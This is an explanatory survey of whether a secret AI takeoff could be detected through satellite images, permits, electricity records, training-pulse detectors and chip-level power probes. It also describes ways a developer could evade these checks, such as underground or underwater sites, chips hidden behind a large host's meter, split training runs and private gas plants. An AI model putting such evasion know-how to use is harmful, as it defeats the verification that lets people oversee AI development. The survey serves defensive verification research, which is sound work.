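# Whether compute and energy use would reveal a secret AI takeoff

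## Why computing power is thought to be hard to hide

In the study of AI risk, a takeoff is a rapid acceleration of AI progress towards systems far beyond human ability. A company or a state might start one in secret. But frontier AI runs on many thousands of specialized chips, and the buildings that house them need permits, heavy cooling and, at the largest sites, as much electricity as a city. Could an outsider detect a takeoff by watching the buildings and power lines?

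Much AI policy already assumes that outsiders can see dangerous projects. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Six include satellite surveillance, and five include monitoring of power consumption. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and they write that a desert compound for building superintelligence would be "easily observed by satellite". If large amounts of hardware can be hidden, a treaty can be enforced only on the hardware its parties disclose, and states cannot sabotage a rival's project because they cannot find it.

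### Terms and scale

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. People count it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Chips differ a great deal, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the amount of hardware that matches one Nvidia H100, a common data center chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents that research group's database of data centers, defines a site's H100-equivalents as the number of chips times the peak 8-bit operations per second of each, divided by the H100's own figure, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

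Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 MW, about as much as 8,000 American homes. OpenAI's figures are fairly close to this. The company has disclosed that it had about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates to be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11 MW per 10,000. The same estimates give about 19 MW per 10,000 two years earlier, so a building with a fixed power supply can hold more compute each year.

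Training is computation that produces or changes a model. Inference is running the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own AI researchers. The distinction affects what kind of takeoff to look for. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic scenario as a feedback loop in software, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a takeoff that runs on this loop without more hardware. It might require no new buildings, and some writers think nobody outside the company would notice it.

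### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring hardware. It is about AI governance in general rather than secret takeoffs, and it compares how realistically a government could control compute, data, algorithms and human talent. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy easily, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper therefore argues that compute is excludable (people can be denied access to it), quantifiable, detectable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

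Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut a customer off. A published algorithm can't be controlled this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute can be measured because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs, how much memory it has, and how fast its links to other chips are. Talent has no comparable specifications, and proxies such as citation counts measure it poorly.

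The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow at several points. One company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find the same bottlenecks still in place in 2026, and add that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Because there are so few manufacturers, an outsider can start with them and try to trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures showing that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They expect further work to account for much of the rest and leave on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is high, since Epoch AI puts Anthropic's entire compute use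 at the end of 2025 at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Computing power is thought to be hard to hide because developers make better models by using more of it, which requires large facilities. Over thirteen years, the compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. The computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips. The chips have to sit close together because they exchange data constantly during training, and distance slows the exchange. Tens of thousands of chips in one place use a lot of power and turn it into heat, so they also need cooling equipment on a similar scale.

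Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kW, so the 2,500 servers need more than 25 MW before counting networking, storage or cooling. A data center for such a cluster covers several football fields, can cost billions of dollars, and needs permits and an allocation of power. These are all external signatures, meaning traces of AI activity that someone outside the company can observe. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide were above 100 MW in 2023.

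These numbers date from early 2024, when an AI supercomputer drew "up to dozens of megawatts". Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that AI data centers together reached about 30 GW in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The 2024 argument has therefore become stronger for the biggest sites.

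The argument is weaker for smaller sites, mostly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. This is an unusual combination, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in an ordinary-looking 12-metre shipping container. They conclude that outsiders can still mostly detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The threshold relies heavily on one image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four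 below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a precise threshold, but the cooling argument makes it believable that smaller sites are harder to detect.

### The limits the authors conceded

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that their case might fail. An operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Trends that leave less to detect are a more serious problem. Better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations every year, and better chips do more operations for the same money. If developers learn to split one training run across many sites that exchange little data, no single site has to be large. Some dangerous models may also never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations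 to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took.

The paper answers the worry that small actors could catch up unseen by distinguishing a fixed level of ability from the frontier. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper, but building next year's best model gets more expensive, so as long as greater scale keeps producing better models, the leaders will be few and their data centers enormous. This is a reasonable answer to that worry, but it is less helpful on the question of a secret takeoff. A software-driven intelligence explosion is extremely fast algorithmic progress, which the paper lists as a weakness, and it would most likely happen at a company whose enormous data centers everybody already knows about.

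### From a property to a set of methods

Later in 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues) listed ten ways a government could detect hidden computing power, grouped by how much cooperation each requires. A state can use some of them alone, such as satellites, informants and customs data. Others require the suspected country to let inspectors in. The rest require chipmakers to change the hardware, for instance so that a chip reports its own location.

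Commercial satellites can resolve details smaller than a metre, enough to pick out a data centre's specialized cooling units or deliveries of equipment. Wasil and colleagues put particular hope in infrared images, since a hall full of processors gives off heat that is difficult to mask even when the building looks ordinary. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images in a similar way, to check states' declarations about their nuclear sites and to plan inspections. An evader could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting the whole data centre underwater, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could run such a site at the size needed to train a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that images help most when combined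 with visits to suspect sites.

A government can monitor energy use through grid data, obtained by espionage if necessary, or through its own measuring devices. If it knows how much energy reaches a site and how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy, it can estimate how many operations the site carried out, and from that how large the site is. Economists have similarly compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures to look for exaggeration. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring coarse and think it may catch only large violations. An operator can also hide the demand by putting the data center inside a power plant or generating its own electricity. By the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of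 megawatts.

### Existence, size and use

An outsider might learn that a facility exists, how large it is, or what its chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. A satellite can find an unauthorized data center. A forbidden training run inside a permitted data center is a matter of software, and they say the methods a state can use alone are of limited use for detecting it. Even on-site inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity.

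How much anyone can learn also depends on who is looking. Members of the public can buy satellite images, read permits and collect company statements, and Epoch AI has used such material to map sites that hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. From this they can learn where the buildings are and roughly how big they are, but often not which company is renting the chips or what share of a site it has. An electric utility knows more about size because it meters the supply, and an intelligence agency can add stolen documents, intercepted messages and informants. An inspector on site could measure the power and network traffic directly and ask to see logs.

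Even an inspector would find it hard to tell what chips are being used for. The instructions that reach a chip are so low-level that workloads "are not always legible", according to Sastry and colleagues. They suggest internet traffic as one clue, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant traffic, while a cluster in training mostly reads data stored nearby. But a model working for the company's own researchers would also send little traffic out of the building, so this test alone could not distinguish automated AI research from an ordinary training run. Sastry and colleagues also warn that overhead images may not be enough to verify whether a site is running AI at all, because most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware.

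The arguments for detectability mainly show that outsiders could tell that a data centre exists and how big it is, but a secret takeoff would depend on how its computing power is used. That use can change without new buildings or chips. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users, whereas a higher share had gone to research and training the year before. This shift was a decision about what to run, and a shift in the other direction, towards AI systems doing AI research, could happen in the same data centres on the same chips.

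Hendrycks and colleagues face this problem too, and want inspections partly so that states do not sabotage data centers that only run consumer services. Wasil and colleagues come closest to naming the case. They list the use of AI for AI research "that could trigger uncontrolled AI development" among the things a future treaty might prohibit, and leave the problem of detecting it to future work.

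## What satellite images and permits show

Epoch AI's public database of data centers is a good test of how much an outsider can learn without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it that November with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later the database listed 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, the power available to computing equipment. Their facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead, was 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

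### Finding a site

Most leads come from text, such as company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. In Mississippi, Epoch AI started from a *New York Times* report about Amazon data centers. Its researchers searched Madison County in Google Earth until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site nearby.

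Relying on text is a weakness for catching a secret project, since its owner would presumably not announce it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a contributor to Epoch AI's database, concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Even a very large one may look too generic to pick out unless someone already knows roughly where it is.

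Once researchers have the right area, they look for a combination of features that warehouses and factories lack:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment rarely fits indoors.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows of plain boxes beside the building.
- A substation, where the site connects to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building. Even sites that generate their own electricity nearly always get a grid connection eventually.

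Permits provide much of the information that images don't. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit documents give their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup to carry the site's peak load, in which case the generators' total capacity gives a rough estimate of that load. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup than their peak load. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, which images can't show before the land is cleared.

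Analysts can also use satellite images to check companies' claims. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from 3 April, and that the steel was only nearing completion around August.

### From fans to chips

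Epoch AI's main calculation starts from the cooling equipment, because the electricity that chips draw turns into heat that something has to remove. Its researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They count the units in an image sharp enough to show the fans (about 30 cm per pixel), and then calculate:

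IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

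The first step can work well, as it did for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model uses these figures to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4,396 W of heat removed for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 MW.

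The two figures agree to within 1%, but this only confirms the method of estimating cooling capacity from the fans. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that much cooling should support at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists 79 MW for each building. Perhaps some of the towers are spare, in which case counting towers alone would overestimate the IT power by more than a factor of two.

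The next step converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, and Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.14 for it. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, it uses 1.74 for the two combined, so a 1,000 W chip accounts for 1,740 W of IT power. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each to get the site's compute, then converts the result into H100-equivalents.

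If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can instead estimate power from the number of chips, a method it trusts more. But outsiders usually don't know even which type of chip was installed. Epoch AI then infers the type from its estimates of which chips the owner had been acquiring, assuming that chips are installed about three months after they are sold.

Estimates of a building's computing capacity depend heavily on which chips it is assumed to hold, and satellite images don't show the chips. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that the building that opened in April 2024 has the capacity of 40,000 H100s and the one that opened around June 2026 has that of 111,000, although both have 79 MW of IT power. The estimates differ because Google is likely to have put different chips in each building.

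Epoch AI compared six estimates of power at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses. Some were direct reports and others came from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Estimates with this spread can distinguish a 150 MW building from a 300 MW one, but they would not reveal that an operator had fitted in a fifth more equipment.

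### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 100 MW therefore probably has between 71 and 140 MW. When Epoch AI compared the cooling model with other reference values, such as estimates from chip counts, the model's results were 77% to 118% of those values. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it using the same reference data.

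A cooling unit's real capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, although the researchers have not seen errors that large in practice. They can also misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW for a building much too small to use that much power.

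Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower bar outside the United States. Much of the missing compute is probably in older or smaller data centers that nobody is hiding, so the figure is not a detection rate. It also doesn't measure what share of deliberately hidden sites Epoch AI would find.

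Coverage is better for the largest sites, which Epoch AI has prioritized. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Varying the data to allow for errors gave a range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt. In November 2026 the largest site by power was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, and the largest by compute was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

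Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In the 2025 launch data, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. It dates the start from visible land clearing or permits. By default, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. Because construction takes this long and low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days, outsiders would probably have a year or more of warning before a takeoff that needed a new gigawatt site. In June 2026, Epoch AI predicted that no site would have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

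### What the images leave out

Satellite images show much less once construction ends. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the visible signs of activity at a finished site may be just parked cars, which show only that staff are probably there. Thermal images may help. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can resolve heat sources as small as 3.5 m. But heat would show only that the equipment is running, not what it is computing.

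Outsiders often don't know who is using a site either, because AI companies' rental deals with firms such as Oracle and Amazon are often secret, according to Epoch AI. In China, even the chips' owner can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at one site, equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

The cooling model also doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Researchers can't always use permits instead, because many local governments, particularly outside the United States, don't publish them. Without permits, researchers know little about a site's future until construction is under way.

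### A test in Inner Mongolia

These methods are harder to apply in China, which is also the more important case if the worry is a state project. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. For the remaining four apparently complete buildings, which have dense cooling equipment, the model gave 286 MW of IT power.

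The images also show signs that three of the four buildings were running. In one image, there seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning as the satellite takes the picture.

The images were not enough to estimate how much computing equipment was inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 216 MW for the same four buildings, apparently because it multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in the area that are occupied. The three running buildings account for 170 MW of that total. Cottier and Bye based their chip count on estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for a four-month lag before installation. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

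The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate is much less precise than Epoch AI's usual figures for power. The range is still narrow enough to show that the campus is far behind Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much compute. The study therefore suggests that analysts can measure a site abroad, even without American-style permits. It is weaker evidence that they can find one, because Horinger is Huawei's flagship AI data center. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion of one of the buildings.

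### How small a site can be

Epoch AI chose its cutoff of about 100 MW to focus its effort. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of satellite images much lower, at around 10 MW or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they expect cooling equipment to look ordinary below that size. Large cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and a 0.1 MW site needs only packaged air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but the outside of the building would still look ordinary.

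Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier, the basis for that threshold, is weak evidence for the exact number. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the four sites it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and were the only sites in its sample below 10 MW. The sample therefore had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, since a classifier that catches half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities not reflected in open research.

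Recognizing a data center in a test sample is easier than finding one in an entire country. Even a low rate of false alarms among millions of ordinary buildings would flag far more buildings than anyone could visit. Electricity records could narrow the list, though they also have problems.

Chip sales offer another way to look for missing compute, and one that doesn't depend on the size of the building. Beyond the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI's ownership data trace to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten count 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonging to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. (They call these chips, but Epoch AI gives their total of 20.2 million in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.)

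Even these totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from demand for AI services and estimates that China has between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Even when a chip's buyer is known, its location may not be.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. In September 2024, 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the largest AI data center in the world. That is now about 9% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest known site, and anyone trying to overtake the leading companies from a hidden site would have to do it with no more than that.

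## What electricity demand shows

Satellite images become unreliable for sites below about 10 MW, but even a small AI site uses an unusual amount of electricity. Ordinary meter readings from a whole region could help an outsider find a site that nobody knew about. Power records could also help show what a known site's chips are doing, but an investigator would need a much faster meter on the premises.

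### One load among millions

National statistics are too coarse for either task. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the power industry research institute EPRI, puts the current share at 4% to 5%. Annual use of 192 TWh is an average draw of about 22 GW, so a hidden site drawing 32 MW would add only 0.15%. Smith and colleagues project a share of 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The difference between the low and high projections equals the consumption of more than a thousand such sites.

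State totals are not much better evidence of a secret takeoff, because ordinary data center growth could also explain a steep rise in a state's demand. Data centers now account for about 23% of Oregon's electricity use, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026).

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looks at individual customers instead, because a developer could split a training run across many small sites, each holding a full copy of the model. The smallest group of chips Parshall considers is 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW in practice, and cooling adds roughly 60%, so the group needs about 26 kW at the meter. That is roughly the demand of 20 average American households, which use 1.2 kW each.

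An AI site's load is also unusually flat. The load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak, is about 0.5 for most businesses because they close at night, but it stays close to 1 for chips that train day and night. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, far too many to identify an AI site by size alone. But among 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A small AI site with its own meter would therefore stand out in the records that utilities already collect every 15 minutes or every hour.

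Utilities have found smaller loads than the 16 chips would draw. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's utility gave them lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, a seventh of what the chips would use. The practice led to a lawsuit. Parshall doesn't address the privacy questions, but notes that American law protects businesses less than homes against such searches.

The chips are harder to detect from further up the line. At a Caltech substation meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary daytime changes in load reached 30 to 53 kW, enough to hide 16 chips switching on. Parshall then subtracted the readings of the meters downstream, a method called energy balancing, which left a much steadier signal. A 26 kW step was five to seven times the typical noise in that signal, but only slightly larger than its biggest change on an ordinary day.

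British Columbia's electric utility, BC Hydro, used energy balancing across the whole province. It compared the electricity entering each local line with the amount that customers' meters recorded, using about 9,000 measuring points, and sent crews to find the cause of any difference. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year. Parshall estimates that this supplied about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each, or fewer than half as many if ventilation and cooling took a large share of the power.

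Electricity theft fell by more than 80%, but BC Hydro credits the drop to its whole smart-meter program. Theft had been falling since 2012, before the utility began adding the grid devices in October 2014. The precedent is also imperfect because energy balancing finds electricity that nobody is paying for, and a well-funded AI project could pay its bill.

### Hosts and inspections

An operator who wanted to avoid attention could put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that this works only if the business normally uses at least five times as much power as the chips.

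Consider a training run of 10²⁷ operations, far more than GPT-4 took, that has to finish in two years. Parshall assumes that training uses 40% of an H100's peak speed:

Number of chips = 10²⁷ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 days in seconds) ≈ 20,000

At 1.6 kW each, the chips draw 32 MW. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide that load, and all of them are conspicuous places such as refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants. About half generate their own power.

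The two-year deadline assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Parshall calculates that at the current pace, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a later run on better chips and software would overtake it. Finishing the same run in that time would require more than 100,000 H100s, about 170 MW of power, and a host of about 850 MW.

Parshall leaves data centers off the list of hosts, assuming that their owners have declared them and that inspectors check them separately. This is a large omission when looking for a secret takeoff, because an existing data center is the most natural place to put another 20,000 chips. Parshall suggests that power meters inside declared sites could address this omission.

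Splitting the run into smaller groups makes more hosts available, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If S groups are hidden among N possible hosts, and a visit to the right host succeeds with probability d, then the number of random visits needed to find at least one group with probability g is:

Visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 131 groups of 16 chips, and that there are roughly 235,000 places to put them. If inspectors always detect the chips when they visit a place that has them, they need about 5,300 visits over two years for a 95% chance of finding at least one group. Estimates for other cases are below.

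| Size of training run | Sites needed with 16 chips each | Inspections a year | Sites needed with 2,048 chips each | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so none of these numbers is unrealistic. The smallest runs are the hardest to find, but a takeoff would probably need a lot of compute, which would make it easier for inspectors to find.

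The table is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that inspectors know how large the groups are. If they don't, finding a run of 10²⁵ operations requires about 40,000 inspections a year, though finding one of 10²⁷ requires only about 800. The table also assumes that utilities notice every case where the chips add more than a fifth to a host's load. When Parshall tried a very simple screen on real meter data, it missed 17% to 26% of these cases, which would roughly double the inspections needed. If inspectors also overlooked the chips on half their visits, the number would double again.

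A larger problem is getting reliable meter readings. Parshall's method works for a government that can trust its own country's utilities, but journalists and researchers can't get the readings, and a state running the secret project could alter them.

### Data centers with their own power plants

Parshall also leaves out behind-the-meter power, which is electricity that a site generates for its own use and that never passes through the grid. This would have been a minor exception a few years ago, but many developers now build their own gas plants to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

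Cleanview, a research firm that tracks these plants, counted about 2 GW in operation at four American projects in mid-2026. The Colossus 1 and 2 data centers near Memphis accounted for 1,498 MW of that, more than 45 times the load in Parshall's example. Grid records alone would therefore omit much of the power supplied to Colossus 2, the site with the most compute in the world.

The total is growing quickly. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that by October, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity and estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power. Many of the planned plants may never open. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build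 Their Own Power Plants* estimates that 5 to 13 GW will be operating by the end of 2027, depending on delays.

A private gas plant is also hard to hide because it normally needs an air permit and a fuel supply, and it gives off exhaust. In New Jersey, a 400 MW plant for a Microsoft supplier has had trouble getting its air permit, and Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant for a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. Thomas's tracker lists the location, air permit and individual generators of more than 100 plants. One of them, in West Jordan, Utah, is among the largest in operation but opened with almost no media attention. Better Data Center Project has used similar information to estimate pollution from each of Anthropic's sites.

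Published permits are often more useful to the public than grid data, because anyone can read them, while a customer's electricity bill is private. But a permit shows the maximum a plant may produce or emit, not how much power the data center uses on a particular day. A government would also be unlikely to publish permits for its own secret project.

### The pulse of a training run

Even slow power data can give investigators some indication of how busy a known site is. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability when training but, in 2030, at 20% when serving users. A site that switched from serving users to training might therefore draw noticeably more power, but it would also draw more if it gained customers or installed more chips.

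The rhythm of the power draw is more informative. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then exchange results before any of them can start the next step. They draw less power during the exchange, by about 30% in published measurements, so the load of the whole site rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the system adds new ones to the batch as old ones finish.

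Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this pulse. It can't simply look for one fixed frequency, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network can change the pace for hours. The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second stretches and measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies. It then chooses one frequency per stretch, looking for the path with the highest score:

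Score = (sum of contrasts − sum of jumps) ÷ number of stretches

The contrast is the logarithm of the swing's strength at the chosen frequency, relative to the median for that stretch. A jump is the change in frequency from one stretch to the next, counted in sixteenths of a hertz. A real pulse scores well because it stays strong while its frequency changes slowly. Random noise may be strong at one moment, but following it requires many large jumps.

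Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute traces from a simulated inference site would exceed it. At that threshold, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operator was not trying to hide them, and all of them when the pace was fairly steady. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the pace was perfectly steady but only 23% when the pace drifted moderately.

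The meter has to take at least two readings a second; with only one, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary commercial meters measure much faster internally, but they typically save only the total for each 15 minutes, which averages away hundreds of pulses. Parshall found no American utility that collects data this often from commercial customers, except in pilot projects. So someone would have to install a suitable meter at the site and make sure the operator couldn't tamper with it.

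A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, since a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the evidence over time. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The main weakness of these results is that all the power traces were simulated. The model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and haven't compared it with a real site. A regular pulse could also have a harmless cause. On a real A100 chip, the power-management system produced one by itself, and a company processing a large batch of documents overnight might do the same. The detector can therefore identify a training-like rhythm at a site, but it can't confirm that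 the site is training a model.

Kimpson and colleagues also exclude asynchronous training, in which the chips don't all wait for one another, and any run that pulses outside the range they search, 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. That range may be too narrow, because Parshall examined power logs from three real jobs on 8 or 16 chips and found pulses 10 to 16 seconds apart, or at most 0.1 a second. Larger jobs may pulse faster, but a practical detector would probably have to search a wider range.

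Parshall added these logs to recordings from real electrical networks and could often pick out the pulse at the meter of a single building. The results were much less consistent further up the power line. Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendices describing these tests. Even one false alarm a day on each of the country's 200,000 local power lines would add up to six million a month. For now, the pulse is more useful for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one.

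### Probes on individual chips

Better experimental evidence comes from measurements closer to the hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and handled 25 other workloads, including idling. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

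The clearest sign of training was a drop in the chip's power draw at the end of each step, when it updates the model's weights. The drop occurs because the update depends mostly on memory, and inference has no equivalent. Because the sign comes from a single chip rather than from thousands working in sync, the method might also work on asynchronous training, though Gargiulo and Kulp did not test that.

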